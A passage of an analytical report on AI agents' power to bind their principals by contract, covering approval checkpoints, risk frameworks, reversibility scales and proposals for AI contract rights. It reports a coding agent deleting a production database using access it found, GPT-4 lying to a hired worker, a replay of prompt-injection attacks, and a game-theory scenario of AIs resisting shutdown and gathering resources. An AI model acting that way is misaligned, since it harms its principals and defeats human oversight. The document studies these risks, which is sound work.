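Developers also build checks into their agents. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists user confirmations for "high-impact actions" and a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites. When the agent launched in July 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that OpenAI had trained it to ask permission for tasks with real-world consequences, such as online purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. The Decoder reported at the time that sending emails required watch mode.

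Purchases and emails cover most of the ways an ordinary user could end up with an obligation, but the wording leaves some doubt about the rest. For example, an agent might not treat signing up for a free trial that turns into a paid subscription as high-impact, because it costs nothing on the day.

Some designs don't require approval for each purchase. Google's payment protocol also accepts limits set in advance, and the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal experiment needed no approval.

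IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint at which a person should approve an agent's action:

- High-stakes actions, including any that "may trigger liability".
- Irreversible actions, among which it counts deleting data permanently, sending communications and making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal.
- Anything the user has chosen to check, such as purchases above a certain amount.

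The reference to liability comes closer to describing the power to bind others than anything in OpenAI's public wording, because it concerns the legal result of an act rather than its type. It is also hard to program, since the system must judge whether each email may trigger liability, whereas a $500 payment limit only requires comparing two numbers. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt. It also warns against leaving such an agent unsupervised for long periods.

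A confirmation changes who makes the decision, but it doesn't make the resulting contract less binding and can make it more so. If the bakery's agent exceeds its instructions, the owner may be able to argue that the supplier had no reason to trust the agent. An owner who has clicked "approve" can no longer argue this, because the click gave the agent actual authority.

Much therefore depends on whether people read what they approve, and Hsu and colleagues require evidence that they do. A deployment qualifies for tier T2, in which a person approves every material action, only if its logs show reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If the logs show people approving everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless errors to see how many the reviewers catch. If the bakery's agent proposes one bad contract a day and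 the owner catches 60% of planted errors, about two bad contracts will go through in a five-day week, assuming real errors are equally easy to spot.

The Responsible AI Institute adds that companies tend to relax confirmation requirements as they grow more confident in an agent. Each change may be reasonable, but after 18 months the agent may be very different from the one they assessed.

### One model in three jobs

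Suppose the bakery uses the same model for three jobs. The first agent reads suppliers' contracts and answers the owner's questions about them. The second drafts contracts for the owner to send. The third accepts suppliers' contracts worth up to $10,000 by email and refers anything larger to the owner. All three work through their tasks alone while the owner can watch and intervene, and all three see confidential documents. Applying the published definitions gives roughly these ratings:

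| Framework | Reads contracts | Drafts contracts | Accepts contracts up to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Low authority | Somewhat higher, because it can write | Higher again, because it can execute transactions |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Read access | Read and write access | External communications, perhaps financial actions, and an explicit grant of decisional authority |
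| IMDA | Internal and read-only | Internal, can write, easy to reverse | External, hard to reverse, may need approval because of liability |
| Liu and colleagues | Action authority 1, medium risk | Action authority 2, medium risk | Action authority 3, high risk |
| Hsu and colleagues | A1 and A2, tier T0 | A1 to A3, tier T0 | A7 or A8, plus A9 if it also pays; tier T3 |

Every framework treats accepting a contract as more serious than reading one. This supports the sceptic's case, because assessors would catch the most obvious difference in binding power without a new axis.

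ARC puts the reader and the drafter in the medium tier, because both see confidential documents, and rates only the third agent higher. But an assessor who copied the paper's example of a commerce agent would leave all three at medium. ARC also doesn't score the size of a commitment, so a limit of $10 million would get the same action authority rating as a limit of $10,000. Hsu and colleagues would record the limit with the controls, which include caps on the value, volume and speed of transactions.

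Their action classes let an assessor classify the same act in two ways. Accepting a contract by email is hard to reverse if it counts as a communication (A7) and partially reversible if it counts as a limited transaction (A8). The autonomy tier also shifts from T0 to T3, although the owner supervises all three agents in the same way. It shifts because T0 means that an agent cannot act at all, so the autonomy scale already includes a judgment about permitted actions. If these two established axes overlap, some overlap between binding power and reversibility is a weak reason to reject binding power as a new axis.

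Two versions of the third agent could differ only in what the bakery has told its suppliers. In one, it has told them about the $10,000 limit. In the other, it has told them only that the agent is its buyer. If the agent misreads a price list and accepts a $40,000 contract, the bakery might owe the full amount in the second version because of apparent authority, but probably nothing in the first. Both versions would get the same rating in every row of the table.

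A careful assessor could record the difference under the playbook's operating context or under O in the formula for a deployment's scope. But neither description directs the assessor to check what the suppliers have been told. Later reviews might miss it too, because the Responsible AI Institute wants changes in an agent's capabilities to trigger a new classification, and a letter to a supplier doesn't change the agent's tools, data or skill.

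A small remedy could be one extra line in Section C that records who has reason to think the agent can bind the bakery, and up to what amount. A sceptic could accept that line and still deny that binding authority is a separate axis of risk, since a form can include a useful question without scoring the answer. The line would probably be enough for a company with ten suppliers. A bank with thousands of agents would want some way to sort the answers, which would make the line more like a rating.

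### Authority an agent does not have

Many systems use one agent to direct others. The playbook's rule for these is that an agent "cannot delegate authority it does not itself hold". When one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do:

**Permission for the task = caller's permissions ∩ called agent's permissions**

Suppose the bakery has a planning agent that may read stock records and email suppliers, and a buying agent that may email suppliers and order up to $500 of flour. When the planner calls on the buyer, the buyer may use only the permission they share, which is to email suppliers. It may ask a mill for its prices but may not order flour, even though it could on the owner's instructions.

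IMDA similarly recommends that people not be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. Both rules prevent a common trick in which someone who lacks access gets a more privileged program to act for them.

Neither rule controls what the mill may reasonably believe. If the buying agent emails the mill an order for ten sacks at $45 each, the mill sees a $450 order from the agent that orders every week and cannot tell that the planner started the task. The bakery may well owe the $450 under apparent authority, even though the planner passed on no authority. The playbook's rule is useful for deciding whether the agents misbehaved, but it doesn't determine whether the bakery has to pay.

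The Forum describes an "agent passport" that could narrow this gap. This credential would let other companies' systems verify what an agent has permission to do. If the mill's software had to check the passport before accepting an order, the mill could no longer claim that it didn't know the limits. The passport would have to show the permissions for the particular task, however, because this order would look fine under the buyer's ordinary $500 limit. The playbook also considers a buyer's agent and a seller's agent whose limits do not match, but leaves open how to resolve the conflict.

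Combining agents can also create the reverse problem. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they carry out an action that none could complete alone. Someone who checked each agent's permissions separately might find no agent with the power to commit the company, so Hsu and colleagues would test the whole system and record the combined action.

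### Evidence that the ratings work

None of these frameworks comes with evidence that its ratings predict losses or disputes. The World Economic Forum based its playbook on working groups, workshops and interviews. It expects the profile to speed up deployment and lower risk, but reports no trial.

Singapore's IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and includes accounts of how some of them manage their agents. Dayos, which automates office software, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. The account gives no error rates, and none of the requests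 it lists would commit Dayos to an outside party.

Liu and colleagues applied their rubric only to imagined, typical agents. They acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, and their commerce agent example suggests that this is a serious problem.

In the first phase of the study Hsu and colleagues propose, two institutions would classify the same deployments separately, to see whether they use the same words to describe them. Later phases would test real agents against their profiles, and the research questions include which measures best predict incidents. An agent that accepts contracts by email would be a useful case for the first phase, because a reasonable assessor could put it in A7 or A8, and the two descriptions would differ on how easily anyone could undo the result.

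## Reversibility classes: whether asking "can it be undone?" already covers commitments

The sceptic's strongest argument is that if assessors can't agree on how hard it is to reverse an emailed contract, they may only need a better scale of reversibility. If the bakery could cancel any order at any time for free, it would hardly matter how many its agent placed. If it can't, the harm is roughly the cost of getting out. An assessor who knows that cost knows how dangerous the agent's commitments are, without learning any agency law. Asking whether an action can be undone also covers deleted files and leaked secrets, which a measure of binding power would miss. Singapore's framework already treats a contract as one kind of change that is hard to reverse.

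### Compensating actions

The idea of undoing one act with another comes from database theory. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting transactions that were long enough to hold up shorter ones into sequences of smaller transactions. If a sequence stops partway, the database runs "compensating transactions" to amend what it has already done. Compensation adds a new act without erasing the first. When a shop refunds a customer, for example, both the original payment and the refund stay in its accounts.

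In April 2026, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, applied this idea to AI agents. They sort actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible:** another action exactly undoes it, such as deleting a file the agent has just created.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a further action gives an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
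- **Irreversible:** compensation is impossible or far too expensive, as with a settled payment.

The paper focuses mainly on users who change their minds halfway through a task. The overhead of adapting consists of compensation and the work the agent has to abandon. A better planner cannot avoid the compensation once the agent has acted. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, going back only to the earliest conflicting step worked about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

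In *Quoine* and at Knight Capital, simple software created enormous obligations, which suggested that binding power does not depend on capability. But Zhai and colleagues find that reversibility does not depend on capability either. This helps the sceptic, because it means the two cases give no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

Their summary measure, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, is less useful for commitments. An agent with nine tools for reading and drafting and one for signing leases would score 0.9, which suggests low risk.

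Researchers also disagree about how to classify the same act. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, classifies external email as impossible to reverse. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't release the bakery from a contract it has just accepted.

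### The classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give the most detailed scale in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November by Two Much Labs in Singapore. They rate each action assuming it works as requested, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each class. The examples here apply their definitions to the bakery.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
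| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Read the stock list |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Edit a private recipe file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Place an order that the shop will cancel for $10 |
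| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Delete data that only the hosting company can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | Send the customer list to a stranger |

An R1 rating depends on what Waghmare and Sufi call a declared recovery contract, which is a statement of what makes recovery possible, not an agreement between two parties. It has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already be able to restore that state "without another person's intervention", and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An order fails the last condition as soon as the mill receives it, so R2 is the best rating an ordinary contract could get.

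A classifier applies the scale using fixed rules rather than a language model. It checks both the tool and the details of the request, because the same database tool can read a record or destroy one. The most serious effect determines the class, and an unknown tool gets R4 unless it comes with trusted safety labels. A deployer can lower a rating by documenting a reason, unless the act discloses information to outsiders. If the lower rating relies on a backup, the system must confirm the backup before the agent acts.

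By default, a separate gate then stops to ask the user about R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves the user's existing permissions in force for the rest. It can also take earlier steps into account. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the deployer has approved every destination.

### How well the scale works

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 R4 and only 18 R2.

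MCP tools can already carry labels marking them as read-only, destructive or able to reach the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The translated class differed from the new rating for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 20 tools, the labels would have let the agent proceed where the new ratings required it to ask. For another 41, the agent would have had to ask only under the labels. No combination of labels translates to R2, so MCP has no way to mark an order that the buyer can cancel for a fee.

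The new ratings aren't a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, and Sufi left just one of them there. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about what outsiders might see and who can carry out the recovery. Who can carry it out matters especially for contracts, where the other party may have to agree.

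They also applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public test suites. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack on the agent to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
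| Reversibility gate with session tracking | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The gate catches 11 more attack actions than the much simpler rule of asking before any change, but only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. Without that assumption, both catch 18. The replay therefore offers little evidence that five classes work better than two, and none about disputed contracts. The runs had also finished long before the replay, so nobody knows how users would have responded to the requests.

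The recovery experiments are more informative. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the changes kept the colleague's paragraph, but a person had to decide what to do when both had edited the same line. In another experiment, deleting a database table returned the database to its original state but destroyed a row someone had added since.

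Undoing a mistake can therefore hurt anyone who has relied on it. A mill that buys extra grain to fill the bakery's order is in the same position as the colleague, except that a contract may entitle the mill to compensation.

Waghmare and Sufi say their tests do not establish that the ratings are accurate in general or that the gate reduces real harm. They also say that reversibility should not replace checks on severity or authorisation.

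### Reversibility as a condition for paying

The case for reversibility is easiest to make for payments. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, an article in the newsletter *Base Layer*, calls reversibility "the missing axis". In its main example, an agent sends digital currency to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a simulation succeeds, but the recipient can't access the money.

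The article proposes that a payment system should also check whether it can undo a mistake at acceptable cost and speed. Card payments are highly reversible because of chargebacks, bank wires rank in the middle, and most blockchain payments rank lowest. The harder a payment is to recover, the more evidence the agent needs before sending it. For example, the agent might send a tiny test payment, then send the rest only after the recipient confirms the test through another channel.

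A finance director might prefer to budget for the losses, as companies do for fraud. According to the article, fraud losses are fairly predictable because they come from many separate events, whereas an agent can repeat one error thousands of times. Knight Capital's experience supports this. By its own account, the article's method fails if someone misclassifies a payment or the test payment doesn't resemble the real one.

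The bakery could use the same caution with a new mill by ordering one sack before a year's supply. But getting the money back does not necessarily end the deal. If the bakery wins a chargeback for flour it accepted, it may still owe the mill the price. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, a draft design for refundable purchases by agents, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) set a deadline after which their system stops processing refunds. They warn that the deadline limits "what the escrow will do, not what the parties owe".

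### A refundable order, a deleted database and a flour contract

Suppose the bakery's owner lives in the European Union and has an agent buy a mixer for use at home. The order binds both sides, but EU law lets the consumer, not the seller, cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If the price goes up before delivery, the seller must still supply the mixer at the old price, while the owner can return it for little more than the postage. The order is binding but easy to undo, and the sceptic would be right to rate it a small risk.

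That cancellation right belongs to consumers. If the same agent used the same button to buy the same mixer for the bakery, the bakery might be unable to cancel. A deployer could record this difference under the R0 to R4 scheme, which lets a rating depend on who is acting, but somebody would have to know the law first.

In April 2026, a coding agent caused severe damage at PocketOS without making any new deal. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. The best account is Railway's own, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found a token on the user's computer that gave it access to the whole account. It then sent Railway a command to delete the storage volume that held the database, though nobody had told it to delete anything.

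Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when a customer deleted them through its website, but deleted them immediately when the command came from software. Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data. The founder's widely read post, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, came too early to include the recovery. It dates the deletion to 24 April and describes the next morning, when rental companies had customers arriving for cars and no record of who they were.

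Those renters presumably still had a right to their cars, because deleting the record of a booking does not cancel the booking. Crane also found that the payment system was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the old backup PocketOS was using.

The incident shows that an act can be hard to undo without binding anyone, but the sceptic never denied this. It also shows how quickly a reversibility rating can change. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers could now undo software deletions for 48 hours too. Weeks earlier, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer that a deletion on 13 April was permanent. The same command could have been rated R4 based on that answer, R3 after the PocketOS recovery, and perhaps R1 from May.

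Contracts tend to be expensive to undo just when one side wants to undo them. Suppose the bakery wants to leave its $24,000 flour contract after three deliveries, with $18,000 of flour still to come. If the market price has fallen by 20%, the mill would lose $3,600 by selling that flour to someone else, so it will probably want about that much to release the bakery. A court would usually award a similar sum if the bakery stopped buying. If the price has risen by 20%, the mill would gladly end the contract, but the bakery would want to keep it.

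### Undoing alone and undoing by agreement

PocketOS and the bakery both needed an outsider's help, but the outsiders had different interests. Railway gave up little by restoring the data, and it had a reputation to protect. The mill would give up $3,600 by helping and can reasonably refuse. R3 doesn't distinguish between the two cases, since it covers any recovery that needs a human or an outside process.

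| Act | Who can undo it | Likely cost | New claims it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's online order in the EU | The buyer alone, for 14 days after delivery | Return postage | Buyer and seller can hold each other to the deal, unless the buyer cancels |
| PocketOS deletion in April | Only Railway | Days of disruption | None under a new deal |
| The same deletion from May | The customer alone, for 48 hours | Little, if someone notices quickly | None under a new deal |
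| Year's flour contract | The bakery and the mill together | Whatever they negotiate | Each can demand performance or damages |

Technical control does not settle who can undo a deal, as Quoine found in court after it reversed B2C2's trades.

Railway could also make deletions reversible by changing its own software, which took about a week. The bakery can get a 48-hour right to cancel only if the mill agrees to it, possibly for a fee, or a legislature imposes it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a technical version of this problem, noting that methods for undoing an agent's work assume that external systems cooperate. It proposes redesigning those systems so that they can reverse all the effects of a task. A mill's ordering system could include such a feature, but the mill would still decide whether to offer it.

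Mohammadkhani and colleagues specify who may undo a payment at each stage. While the money is on hold, the system's operator can cancel the payment. The buyer can reclaim the money on their own only after the hold expires. Once the seller has the money, only the operator can send a refund, and the seller's booking system calculates the amount. Although the system is built around refunds, it records who may sign offers separately from who may undo payments, because whoever holds the signing key can bind the seller to prices and terms within set limits. The design is only a company's draft, with no measured results yet.

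### What a finer scale could include

The sceptic can accept all this and add detail to the scale. For each act, the assessor could record who must agree to undo it, the likely price and the deadline. The flour contract's entry would be "the mill, about $3,600 if prices fall 20%, no deadline". The bakery could learn most of what it stands to lose from that entry.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have already built a graded score. For an action that an agent can only compensate for, they calculate:

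**Score = confidence in the rating × (1 − loss from compensating)**

At full confidence, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 gives 0.7. The system blocks anything that scores below 0.8. But the loss is a weight that a person assigns to a kind of cost, such as a cancellation fee, so a $10 fee and a $10,000 fee get the same score unless that person gives them different weights.

Blocking actions that are hard to undo can also make an agent perform worse. In simulated customer service, the system improved results in 8 of 18 combinations of model and industry. It helped weaker models with airline bookings, but one stronger model's average score in retail fell from 0.383 to 0.173. A likely reason is that customers often ask for things that are hard to undo.

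Email is harder to classify on any such scale. Waghmare and Sufi put every message meant for outsiders in R4, so a question about a mill's opening hours gets the same rating as an email accepting a year's flour. Under their suggested policy, the agent could send neither alone. This would prevent the bad contract, but it would also stop the agent from sending almost any outside email by itself. To rate the two emails differently, the assessor must first work out which one commits the bakery, because nobody can estimate the cost of leaving a contract without knowing whether there is one.

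A finer scale would also need to specify whose position it measures, because a supplier may lose money by relying on an email that the bakery can disown at no cost to itself.

Classifying actions by reversibility also accounts for the drawbacks of a commitment but not its benefits. Zhai and colleagues suggest designing actions to be reversible by default, which is good advice for file storage but can defeat the purpose of a contract. If either side could cancel freely and the price of flour rose by 20%, the mill could end the contract, and the bakery would pay $3,600 more for the nine remaining deliveries. The bakery signed for a year partly to avoid such an increase.

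Finally, a single score can hide the right remedy. Suppose the agent deletes the bakery's sales records, and a recovery firm will restore them for $3,600, which is also what it costs to leave the flour contract. Both problems need outside help. But if the owner does nothing, the bakery merely goes without the records, whereas the mill can keep delivering flour and demand payment. A backup would have solved the first problem but not the second. Telling the mill beforehand that only the owner's signature counts would have prevented the contract problem, and the owner might still argue that the agent had no authority to sign, but neither would help with the lost records.

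The sceptic can reasonably reply that commitments could be a category within reversibility, with their own controls, just as an insurer can put fire and flood on one scale of losses even though sprinklers don't stop floods. This approach would work if assessors remembered to ask who has reason to rely on the agent's word, but neither the R0 to R4 scheme nor POLAR's score includes that question.

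## Contract rights for AI systems and the question of large-scale risk

The rest of society could absorb every loss described so far, including Knight Capital's $460 million. Some AI researchers worry about much worse outcomes, in which AI systems permanently take control away from people or kill large numbers of them. The power to bind might contribute to a disaster on that scale if an agent used contracts to gather resources, if many agents' commitments triggered one another, or if an automated act bound a state.

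### Computing power, labour and credit

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how an AI system with goals of its own could become dangerous. Its owner would want to shut it down or retrain it, and it would have a reason to resist. Computing power helps with almost any goal, and money can buy computing power, human help, weapons and political influence. A capable system could try to get these things by persuading people, making promises or copying itself across the internet.

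Most of these steps need money or deception rather than legal power:

| What the system needs | How it could get it without binding anyone | What the power to bind adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Prepay, or misuse someone else's account | A long contract that its principal must pay for |
| Labour | Pay for small jobs and lie about their purpose | Job offers that a company must honour |
| Credit | Deceive a lender | Loans that its principal must repay |

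The best-known evidence, which concerns labour, comes from early safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers gave it the task of hiring someone on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. It did not need the power to make an enforceable contract for the lie to work. But because the testers had set the task, this is evidence that a system can take one step in gathering resources, not that it would gather them for its own ends.

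Binding power matters most for credit. An agent with $1,000 can prepay for $1,000 of computing power, but if it can also sign for a company with a good credit record, it might get $100,000 worth on credit and leave the company owing the money. A cap on the agent's own account would not limit this kind of borrowing. A cloud provider could limit it by asking a named person at the company to confirm any large contract.

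An AI system might not need a principal if it controlled a company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) discusses Shawn Bayern's demonstration that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. A person must still set up the company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that under existing rules an AI system cannot establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee its management. Legislators could remove this requirement. Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

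### Commitments that set off other commitments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. Suppose the bakery's agent mistakenly orders $24,000 of flour. Within seconds, the mill's agent buys $15,000 of grain to fill the order, and the grain merchant's agent books $2,000 of trucks. If the bakery's owner cancels in the morning, the other two contracts remain. A court might decide that the order never bound the bakery, but that would only move the loss to the mill. Each agent may have stayed within its limit, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

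In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times higher than at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. A completed trade moves money and shares, which an asking price doesn't do until someone buys. So when two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other in 2011 until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook, the result was harmless.

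The crash was still a financial event, far from a threat to human survival, and it involved much simpler software than today's agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread. They expect instability to grow if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents, because those agents might all buy or sell at once.

People may be too slow to step in. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has consulted on how financial institutions should adopt AI. In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P, an individual practitioner, writes that the board's consultation report describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical at scale. Erik P suggests copying cash machines, which pay out only after independent checks on the customer and the account. Software would similarly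 check an agent's identity, provenance, consent, authorisation and liability at the moment the agent acts.

This would stop an agent whose principal had withdrawn consent, but not the flour chain, because all three contracts could pass every check. Hammond and colleagues suggest measures better suited to that problem, such as enforced pauses when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold and limits on how many agents can interact.

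### Automated acts by states

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it to show the danger of a commitment that is very hard to override. They also describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

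Both systems needed only control of weapons, not legal power. Some automated acts by officials, such as buying equipment, would need legal power. The US government can already disown unauthorised contracts under the rule in *Merrill*, but that rule would not help after a missile launch.

Automated threats also give governments a reason to remove people from the decision, because a threat may be credible only if no human can stop it. The sceptic's question about whether anyone can undo the act covers this danger well, and agency law adds almost nothing to it.

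### Binding oneself and binding someone else

Dead Hand also differs from the flour agent because the Soviet Union used it to bind itself, whereas the flour agent binds the bakery. Hammond and colleagues use "commitment" in the first sense, in which an actor binds itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would bring it a penalty.

An AI agent that can bind itself may pose less risk, because its commitments give others a reason to trust it. It could commit to erasing private information after a task, which a person can't do because people can't forget at will. An agent that can bind its principal exposes the principal to its mistakes. An assessor who gave both abilities the same risk score would be treating a safeguard as a danger.

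Self-binding has its own dangers. Ransomware becomes more effective if the criminal can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment. A commitment can also hurt whoever makes it. Hammond and colleagues note that Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer has been partly blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

Today's AI agents have nothing of their own to lose, so a promise alone does not constrain them. Salib and Goldstein would give future AI systems something to lose, while *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes software that makes certain breaches impossible.

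### The game behind AI contract rights

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with future AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with ours. Under current law, such a system would be its maker's property. They model the conflict as a game between two players, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
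| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

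Humans and AIs cannot rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A legal right not to be switched off is also fragile. In one version of the game, this right gives an obedient AI 1,500 and leaves humans 3,500, which is enough to keep both from changing course. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to share. No division then works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

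Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade as the solution. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power. Without enforceable contracts, each exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma, in which honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3 but a side that successfully cheats gets 5. If a court can make the cheating side pay damages and costs, its payoff falls to 2, so both sides keep their promises.

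The two sides can also trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 to each side, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They would withhold the rights to reproduce, self-improve or keep activities private, because those rights could make people less safe.

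### Would trade keep the peace?

The figure of 1,667 depends on payoffs that Salib and Goldstein call schematic. It also ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They write that discounting would generally just mean more exchanges, but this is true only if the discounting is slight. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than a successful attack. At 0.01%, the total is 30,000, which is far more than a successful attack. A small chance at each exchange that the AI's owner will replace it has the same effect as discounting. Contract rights therefore work only if the AI has good reason to expect a long future.

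Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear, either. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1,000 rather than 0. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

For trade to protect people, they must also continue to have something to sell. An AI better than humans at everything could still gain by paying them to maintain its data centres while it did more valuable work. A critical reply to *Beyond Control*, a post supporting the proposal, predicts that an AI economy would soon outgrow humanity and could then ignore it. Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would stop protecting people if an AI became powerful enough to win a conflict with humans with almost no losses, or if it needed the energy that keeps people alive.

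They answer that rights make little difference when an AI system is very weak or very strong. People can control a weak system without granting it rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one would win a conflict anyway. For systems in between, they expect conflict if AIs have no rights, so at worst granting rights would only delay it. But they concede that delay could be dangerous, because an AI that people might once have defeated could use its earnings to become unbeatable. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would reflect how much a breach helped the AI gain power, even if it had done no harm yet. These rules work only if regulators can detect breaches by a system that may be as clever as they are.

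The evidence about trade and peace comes from people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but an AI system that can copy itself may respond differently. The post *From Conflict to Coexistence* notes that there is almost no other formal modelling of games between humans and highly capable AI, so the assumptions have had little testing. Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which proposes similar rights, says the idea appears risky.

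### Promises without assets

In the trading game, a cheater gets only 2 because a court can make it pay damages. An AI with no assets couldn't pay them, so it would still get 5, and a sensible supplier would refuse to deliver first. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that injured people could be left "pursuing empty remedies against assetless AI defendants". A deposit worth more than 2, which the AI would forfeit by cheating, would make honesty more profitable again, but someone has to provide the first deposit.

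This is partly why Salib and Goldstein combine contract rights with property rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI an inalienable right to own its computing resources and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would protect the AI but might make its promises less reliable, because creditors could not seize those assets.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI systems. A supplier could sue the A-corp under its registered name and claim its assets. However, if the owners' liability is limited, an A-corp with $100 in the bank cannot honor a $24,000 flour contract. Compulsory insurance, which *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* mentions as a possible safeguard, would protect the supplier more than the registered name would.

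In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality through human officeholders, whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. Desai and Riedl would likewise hold the companies behind AI agents responsible.

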